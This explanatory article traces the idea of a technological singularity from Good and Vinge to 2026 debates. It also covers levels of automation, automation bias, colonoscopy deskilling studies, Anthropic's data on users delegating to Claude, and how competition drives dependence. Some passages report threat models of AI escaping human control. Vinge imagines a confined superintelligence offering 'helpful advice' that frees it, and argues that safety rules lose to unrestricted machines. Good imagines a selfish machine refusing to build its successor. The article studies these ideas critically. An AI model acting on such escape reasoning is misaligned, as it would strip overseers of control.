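# The technological singularity and growing human reliance on intelligent machines

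## What the singularity means and how reliance is supposed to lead to it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for people to foresee or steer. The machines are artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which are computer systems that do work that requires thought when people do it, such as writing programs, diagnosing an illness or planning an experiment. Most accounts also involve superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking.

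The term "singularity" usually covers two claims. The first is that progress will explode once machines do the work of improving machines. The second is that people will lose the power to direct events because they have handed their decisions to machines. Either could happen without the other, although writers often treat the loss of control as a consequence of the explosion. A society could gradually give up its decisions while technology advanced at an ordinary pace, and a very fast burst of progress could, in principle, leave people in charge of how they used the results.

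The claim about control depends on the difference between delegation and reliance. Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make a decision, with or without a person checking it. Reliance means depending on a machine's decisions so much that doing without them would be difficult or impossible. A bank that lets software approve loans has delegated those decisions, and it relies on the software once it has dismissed its loan officers and its customers expect an answer within a minute, because going back would mean hiring and training replacements.

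### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the theory of computing in his later years. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and how it was changing human life. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Later writers credit the phrase to von Neumann, although Ulam did not say which of the two men chose the word. Ulam also did not mention thinking machines, and he placed the remark straight after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science.

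The expectation that machines would overtake people developed separately, in Britain. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, placed this passage near the start of his timeline of such ideas. The statistician Irving John Good (1951), in his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior at about the point where it could do its own programming.

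Good returned to the subject for more than a decade. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines dealt with the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted that human scientists would take "a back seat" and that machines would make useful suggestions about politics and economics. He thought the machines would have to do so because their own existence would cause overpopulation (by ending disease) and unemployment. People would therefore rely on machines to solve problems that machines had created.

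In a widely quoted passage, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one at an ever faster pace.

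The first half of this follows from the definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at building machines. The definition does not settle how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build, so "unquestionably" is too strong for that part. The philosopher David Chalmers later recast the reasoning as a formal argument with explicit premises. Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely average machine would be a waste of money, but thought that at double the cost it could probably be made ultraintelligent. The other objection was that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. Good replied that it could still improve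 itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good's most famous sentence says that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Under this condition, the machine must not only obey people but also work out how they can control it, so people delegate the problem of control to the machine itself. An article in Gizmodo pointed out that quotations of the passage almost always omit this condition, as well as the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good put the machine's value far above that of the economist John Maynard Keynes in magnitude, but remarked that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative and that the human race might become redundant.

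Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with the word that Ulam had reported. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) argued that the essence of the event was greater-than-human intelligence. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technology that it never properly absorbed. He argued by analogy with evolution that change would be fast. Animals adapt at the rate of natural selection, which tests changes in the world itself, while people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this even faster would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals. Vinge quoted Good's docility condition in full but did not believe in it. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits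 or chimpanzees.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where some regular property of a function breaks down. The standard example is 1/x, which grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the idea of lost regularity and that nothing need become infinite. He also had in mind the singularities of physics, where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. The objection that nothing real grows without limit therefore doesn't apply to Vinge, though it is a fair objection to anyone who reads certain growth equations literally.

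The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He too said that growth rates would stay finite, though they would look vertical to people who had not enhanced their own minds. He argued from trends, estimating that the rate at which new technical approaches replace old ones doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

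Kurzweil differed from Good and Vinge on what happens to people. He expected humans to merge with their technology until no distinction remained. If he is right, people would not hand control to something separate from themselves, because the machines would be part of them. Kurzweil conceded that anyone who declined to merge would be left behind. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil settled on about 2045 for the singularity.

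### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. For each school he separated a modest core claim from a strong one. The core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to conflict.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. Computer chips are an example of acceleration alone. For decades, engineers packed more computing power into each generation of chips and used existing computers to design the next. No machine in the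 process was smarter than its makers, and the trend was regular enough for companies to plan around.

Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that a future made by better minds will differ in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as clever. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, a spectator would have to play at its level. Deep Blue also shows that a machine can be unpredictable without starting an intelligence explosion, since most people could not predict its moves, yet it never designed a better chess computer. It is also evidence against the strong claim,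 because a spectator who could not predict a single move could still predict that it would beat an amateur.

The intelligence explosion is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits a physical limit. This could happen without smooth acceleration beforehand. Suppose AI made little progress for thirty years, and then one system found a way to redesign itself, with each redesign making the next one easier. A forecaster extrapolating from those thirty years would not have predicted this.

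The strong claims conflict when somebody uses past trends in computing to describe the year 2099. If machines cleverer than people arrive before then, the forecast depends on an observer being able to guess what those machines will do, which contradicts Vinge's strong claim. It also depends on progress keeping to the pace set by human engineers, which contradicts the strong claim of the explosion. Evidence for one meaning of the singularity is therefore not evidence for the others. Falling computing costs, for example, support accelerating change but provide very little evidence about whether AI can improve AI.

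In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk agreed, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in the "foothills". TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reported these remarks with replies from two computer scientists. Stuart Russell said that the singularity had not arrived and that Altman did not think it had either, since Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. Roman Yampolskiy said that rapid progress is not itself the singularity. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that the singularity had begun, because AI had started to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own (Clark, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has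 begun*, 2026).

Much of this disagreement is about words. According to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), Altman expects gradual change as AI takes on more research, coding and scientific work. In a 2025 essay, he wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems designing and building more capable successors. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* notes that Altman was careful to distinguish this larval version from an AI that updates its own code completely autonomously. Clark's reason is good evidence of accelerating change, but it bears on an intelligence explosion only to the extent that the science in question is AI research.

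### Vinge's four routes

Good had imagined one machine. Vinge thought that intelligence greater than human could arrive in any of four ways:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between computers and their users become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
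- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Networks and close interfaces lead to the singularity through reliance, without a stand-alone machine. Vinge called work on them "Intelligence Amplification" and thought it much easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. It was also happening without anyone aiming at it. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also believed that the computer systems of 1993 would break down under their own complexity if the people running them could not get help from one another on Usenet, an early discussion network. If he was right, those systems already relied on the network in the full sense, since nobody could have run them without it.

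People can use a machine to help them think without delegating decisions to it. Good recalled the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggesting in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", which would leave the decisions to the mathematician. A user whose intelligence is amplified by a machine starts to delegate when he acts on an answer he could not have checked. Vinge seems to have seen this difference. He found existing decision-support systems too much like oracles, so the projects he recommended included systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

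Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safe route to the singularity, since people would at least take part in it. By the end of the essay he had largely given up this hope. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and humans have instincts about competition that a machine built from scratch might lack. In 2005 he was somewhat more hopeful, because amplification might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached and so keep some control over them. Vinge therefore sees close dependence on machines as a way into the singularity and possibly a means of steering it.

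### The path in five steps

The route from everyday reliance to a singularity is easiest to examine as a series of steps. Most of the steps come from Good and Vinge, though neither presented them in quite this order.

1. Useful delegation: people let machines make decisions that the machines make faster, more cheaply or better. Kurzweil's examples in 2005 included reading electrocardiograms, landing aircraft and granting credit.
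2. Dependence: organisations rearrange their work around the machine, their staff lose the skill or leave, and rivals who use the machine set the pace, until doing without it costs more than anyone is willing to pay.
3. Delegation of AI research: developers hand over the work of building better AI, from ideas and code to experiments, training and evaluation.
4. Self-reinforcing progress: each generation of AI speeds up the building of the next and, if the gains are large enough, an intelligence explosion follows.
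5. Loss of human direction: people can no longer follow what the machines do in time to correct it, or no longer hold the positions from which they could.

The list makes dependence on AI and the delegation of AI research look more closely connected than they are. A hospital that cannot manage without its diagnostic software has done nothing to automate the design of AI. Dependence has to lead to that automation through money and rivalry. Customers who depend on AI pay for more of it, and the companies that build it are under the same pressure to delegate as everyone else. Vinge relied heavily on rivalry, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

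Good's intelligence explosion needs only one sufficiently capable machine, and could in principle begin in a single laboratory while the rest of the world made little use of AI. Dependence could also lead to the loss of human control without an explosion, if AI replaced people step by step in companies, courts and governments until the people who remained had little influence. Researchers call that outcome gradual disempowerment. It would be consistent with the claim about control but not the claim about speed.

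A complete intelligence explosion would not by itself end human control. If the machine is docile, in Good's sense that it tells people how to control it, and they can follow the instructions, they may still decide what it is for. Vinge gave two reasons for doubting this. First, he thought physical confinement would fail. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly, and who would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Second, he thought building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, and human competition would favour the unrestricted ones.

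## Why people hand decisions to machines and stop checking them

Vinge's warnings concern a machine that people are trying to hold back, but people ordinarily start delegating to a machine because it does something useful and they want more of it. A hospital that buys software to spot growths in the bowel, or an engineer who lets a program edit code, usually has evidence that the result will be better or cheaper, so the decision to delegate is easy to defend. It is harder to explain why people who hand over a decision also tend, after a while, to stop checking how the machine makes it.

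### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have had a scale for describing the handover since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, whose operators work through sensors and mechanical arms and can leave part of the job to a computer. They divided the possible arrangements between person and computer into ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), in roughly this form:

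1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
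9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person acts, so an inattentive loan officer leaves applications unanswered. From level 6 upwards, loans go out unless a person intervenes, so the same inattention lets bad loans through. At level 8, the officer has to ask what happened, which she will do only if she already suspects something. At level 9, she is warned of a bad decision only if the system that made it reports it.

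A single scale of automation doesn't show which parts of a task have been automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and pointed out that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A doctor who reads a computer's summary of a patient's history still makes the decision herself, but she bases it on whatever the summary contains, so she has lost some influence. A single scale can also wrongly suggest that more automation always means less human control. An automatic gearbox takes over hundreds of small decisions on every trip, and the driver is as free as ever to choose where the car goes.

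### When checking stops paying

People often climb the ladder because each step saves money. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a firm whose software makes routine decisions. Each wrong decision costs the firm $10,000. A member of staff can check a decision for $20 and catches 80% of the errors. If the software errs in a share p of its decisions, one check saves on average

p × 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000 × p.

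The check pays for itself only if this exceeds $20, which means an error rate above 0.25%, or one decision in 400.

Checking software's work becomes less worthwhile as the software gets better, so people can stop checking without being careless. Suppose each error costs a firm $10,000 and a $20 check catches 80% of errors. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves $80 on average, so the firm should keep checking. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 0.1%, a check saves only $8, and the firm does better to stop. In a million decisions, it will then let a thousand errors through at a cost of $10 million, but checking every decision would cost $20 million and prevent only $8 million of those losses.

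The calculation uses only averages, which is a serious gap when many copies of one system make the decisions, because the copies share the same flaws, whereas different loan officers make different mistakes. If a firm makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, it can expect about ten errors, costing $100,000, and will very rarely see more than twenty. If there is instead one chance in a thousand that a hidden flaw makes all 10,000 decisions wrong, the average loss is still $100,000, but the firm has a small chance of losing $100 million at once, which it might not survive even if it could easily absorb the losses from independent errors.

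Shared flaws also make some checks far more valuable than the formula implies, because finding the flaw in one copy reveals it in all of them. If the firm checks the first 100 decisions before it releases the rest, it spends $2,000 and avoids nearly all of a loss that averages $100,000. Checking a sample can therefore be very profitable even when checking every decision would be wasteful. This depends on staff being able to recognise the flaw, and a person who catches 80% of familiar mistakes might catch none of a new kind.

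The other gap is that the 80% depends on practice. Suppose that staff who seldom check anything get worse at it and catch only 40% of errors. The error rate above which checking saves money then doubles to 0.5%. If they also become slower, so that a check costs $40, it rises to 1%. For software with an error rate of 0.5%, a $20 check originally saved $40 on average, but now a $40 check saves only $20. The decision to stop checking now looks correct, even though the software has not improved. The firm may not even know the error rate any more, because it has to check to find out.

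### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

The firm in the example had a reason to stop checking, but people also stop while checking is still worthwhile. Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In errors of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist skips over a shadow that the software left unmarked. In errors of commission, a person follows the machine's bad advice although better evidence was available, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it.

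People can partly resist this bias. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* describes an experiment in which 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would pass too close to each other, making some alone and others with an aid that was right 90% of the time. It concludes that people can benefit from such advice while limiting how far they misuse it. But an aid that is wrong one time in ten often reminds its users to stay alert. People most want to hand decisions to more reliable machines, and one that is wrong only one time in a thousand would give them almost no such reminders.

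In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate as much as they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. People are bad at both watching and taking over. Experiments on attention had found that even a well-motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something unusual has gone wrong, and an operator who has spent months watching has had little practice.

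Bainbridge raised another problem that applies directly to AI. If a computer has a job because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, then the person cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. She also saw that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, which the next generation would not have done. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. The invented firm would have to pay staff to practise catching errors that the software hardly ever makes, and a manager could easily cut that training from the budget.

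### Evidence from endoscopists

Bainbridge's claim about fading skill has had a prominent test in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of a doctor's performance, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Software that marks suspicious spots on the screen has raised this rate by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use such software perform without it.

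Four Polish centres had introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that turned it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the unaided examinations, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

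Other things changed between the two periods, and an observational study cannot fully separate their effects from the software's. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients off their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist's commentary, identifies remaining differences between the two groups of patients as a major concern. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against blaming AI alone. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest,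 as one would expect if luck had raised some of those early figures.

One of the study's secondary results also makes the deskilling explanation less certain. In the months after the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it before the introduction. If the software helps, and the only change was that doctors got worse at working alone, the aided rate should have been higher than the old unaided rate. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection rates after the introduction, both with and without the software.

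*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share did not change significantly across the three phases (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%). The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Without it their rate was 36.3%, which was no different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between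 patients.

The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one seem unlikely, at least on the Norwegian measure. The two studies are not fully comparable, though, because the Polish doctors still had the software on other days, while the Norwegians knew it was gone. Doctors who expect to have help again may relax more. Three of the less experienced Norwegians also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The evidence that a few months of AI use damages an expert's skill is weak. Neither study tested Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, because the doctors in both had worked without the software before they got it.

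### How much people delegate to current AI

Companies that sell general-purpose AI have some of the most detailed records of how people delegate to it. Anthropic's main product is an AI model named Claude. Claude Code, which runs on Claude, is an agent, meaning an AI system that can use tools to take actions. It writes, edits and runs software. By default it asks the user to approve each action, which is level 5 on the ladder. Users can instead approve everything in advance, and the agent then acts unless somebody interrupts it, which is close to level 7.

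Experienced users are more likely to let an AI agent act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covered millions of interactions and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. The longest turns also grew, a turn being the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, although it fell slightly afterwards. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, with no jump when a more capable model arrived, which suggests that growing trust accounts for part of it.

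The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so the evidence is less one-sided than it looks. Anthropic thinks they had stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. That is plausible, and probably a better use of their attention. However, interruptions are only a rough sign of oversight. About a third of them supplied missing information or a correction, while others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had what they needed. The figures also compare different people. Those who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

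Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Someone can approve an edit to one line of code, but a task with hundreds of steps would need hundreds of approvals. The agents therefore had the most freedom on tasks where a person would find it hardest to reconstruct what they had done.

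Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. People who knew their subject well delegated more with each instruction. A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

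Delegation rises unevenly. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, tracked "directive" conversations on Claude's consumer site, in which users hand over a whole task with little back-and-forth. Their share rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. The researchers thought new product features might have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. They still judged the underlying trend to be towards automation, although three readings in one year are weak evidence of a trend.

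Most of these decisions concern work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more personal kind of handover in 1.5 million conversations on the same site from one week in December 2025. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could leave the user with false beliefs, if the user handed over moral judgements, or if the user handed over decisions and actions that ought to express his own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

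Delegation was most complete in some conversations where users asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more and appeared to send them with few or no changes. A few users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret a decision may never come back to say so. Even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases a day if there were 100 million conversations daily.

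Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than average. If that holds generally, a company that trains its assistant on users' immediate approval will tend to encourage them to hand over decisions, even without pressure from competitors. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had submitted with feedback, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed or different kinds of people were sending feedback.

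All four studies come from Anthropic or include its staff. They cover one company's products and rely on Claude itself for much of the classification. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale. That agreement is good enough for broad comparisons but leaves the exact rates uncertain.

### When reliance extends a person's agency

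In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the head, which gives reason to think that relying on a tool need not be a loss. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. On this view, his dependence on the notebook is no worse than her dependence on her brain, and taking the notebook from him would be more like injuring him than stealing from him.

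This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that relying on a machine is bad in itself, but whether it covers AI depends on the conditions that Clark and Chalmers attached. Otto always has the notebook with him, he can consult it easily, and he trusts what he finds there without checking it. That trust would count as automation bias in a pilot or a radiologist. It is reasonable for Otto because of a fourth condition, that the entries are there because he accepted them earlier, so he need not check them again. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition was strictly necessary for a belief, but it matters a great deal for control. An answer from an AI system is usually new to the person who asked, who has had no earlier chance to accept or reject it.

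People can make up for this if they can judge the result. In the Claude Code sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations had verified successes 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. An accountant who cannot program can now use the tool to create a script that reconciles the books, because she can state the rules it must follow and notice when it gets the month's figures wrong. People with little knowledge of the task got less out of the same tool. Anthropic rated 15% of novices' sessions as verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill and above.

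Losing a skill is compatible with all this if the person did not need it to judge the result. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. He can still get where he wants to go and see whether he has arrived, though he also needs some way to manage if the satellites fail. But someone who can no longer tell whether an apology is sincere or a diagnosis is sound has lost the ability he would need to notice a bad answer.

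Otto also has a protection that users of AI lack, because nobody else writes in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggested that if minds extend into their surroundings, interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. A company can replace the model behind its assistant overnight, and the user may have no way to compare the new answers with the old ones. The reply therefore holds best for someone who sets the goal, can recognise a bad result, and can either notice a change in the tool or do without it.

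It also applies only to the person whose goals the machine serves. Loan-approval software may greatly extend what a bank manager can do, since she can set a policy and have it applied ten thousand times in an afternoon. An applicant whom the software wrongly refuses gains nothing from this, and if the bank has stopped checking the software's decisions, he may have nobody to ask about the refusal.

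## How competition turns many small handovers into dependence

If one bank's software wrongly refuses a loan applicant, the applicant can try another bank, where a loan officer may review the case. That works only while some bank still employs loan officers, and competition can force every bank to let them go, even if every bank would rather keep them.

In a made-up example, two banks serve a town, and each earns $10 million a year while its staff check the software's decisions. A bank that drops the checks can answer customers in a minute instead of a day. If only one bank drops them, it wins customers and earns $13 million, while the other earns $5 million. If both drop them, neither gains an advantage, and the occasional hidden flaw costs them more than they save in wages, so each earns $9 million on average. Whatever its rival does, a bank earns more without the checks ($13 million against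 $10 million, or $9 million against $5 million). Both therefore drop them, and each ends up earning an average of $1 million a year less than before.

In the first year, the banks could agree to restore the checks, and each would gain $1 million a year. Ten years later, the loan officers have left. If each bank must now spend $15 million to hire and train replacements, the agreement would take 15 years to pay for itself, and the managers will probably not sign it.

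This result depends on each bank earning $9 million when both drop the checks. If each earned $11 million instead, the same rivalry would have led to an improvement, as it often has with other machines. Anyone who argues that competition has bad results therefore has to identify a harm that rivals could avoid together but not alone, or one that falls on somebody else, such as the refused applicant.

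### Butler, Wiener and Kaczynski

The worry that useful machines might make people dependent is much older than computers. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a half-joking letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. He proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines gain power by being obedient, and more and more people spend their lives tending them. Butler expected people to end up as the machines' domestic animals, and probably to live better for it. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and breed them, at least until machines could reproduce by themselves. He later reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New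 Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun. It would not prove this, because people who cannot give up a machine may still decide what it does. A modern city, for example, could not survive without its sewers, but they do not govern it.

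The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than they are, simply because it is faster. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. To control anything, a person has to see what is happening, understand it and act in time, and an off switch helps only with the last of these. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they can't feel where their limbs are.

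Wiener's examples were modest. After 10 to 20 hours of training, a draughts program of the time could beat the man who wrote it. A bottle factory set to maximise production might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

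The best-known statement of the whole argument is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many more. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and a friend of one of the wounded, found the passage in a book by Ray Kurzweil and learned who had written it only when he turned the page. Joy (2000) quoted the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in its reasoning.

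Kaczynski began by assuming that machines can do everything better than people. He expected that people would then let machines make more of their decisions because those decisions turned out better. He did not expect people to surrender power deliberately or machines to seize it. Meanwhile, society would grow more complex, until no human could intelligently make the decisions that kept it running. Switching the machines off would then "amount to suicide", and the machines would be in effective control.

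Kaczynski's argument combines Butler's point that people cannot leave the machines with Wiener's that they cannot direct them. But it moves too quickly from dependence to loss of control. People who cannot make a decision themselves can often still judge the outcome, just as a passenger who cannot fly a plane can tell whether it has landed in the right city. They may also be able to replace one system even if they could not switch off all of them. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if the outcomes have become too complicated for people to judge, or if all the available systems share the same faults.

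Kaczynski also thought that if people kept control of the machines, a tiny elite would hold that control and would no longer need anyone else's work. This half of the passage needs no assumption about how machines behave, and recent writers have developed it the furthest. When Joy raised his fears with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is a weak reply to Kaczynski, who was describing people who get used to each change.

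### The crash of 6 May 2010

Competition in financial markets has removed people from many trading decisions. A trader who offers to sell shares at a fixed price loses money if news raises their value and somebody buys them before he can withdraw the offer. A program can withdraw it in a fraction of a second. Firms that kept a person involved in each of these decisions lost money to firms that did not, so by 2010 much of the trading in American shares and futures ran without anyone approving individual orders.

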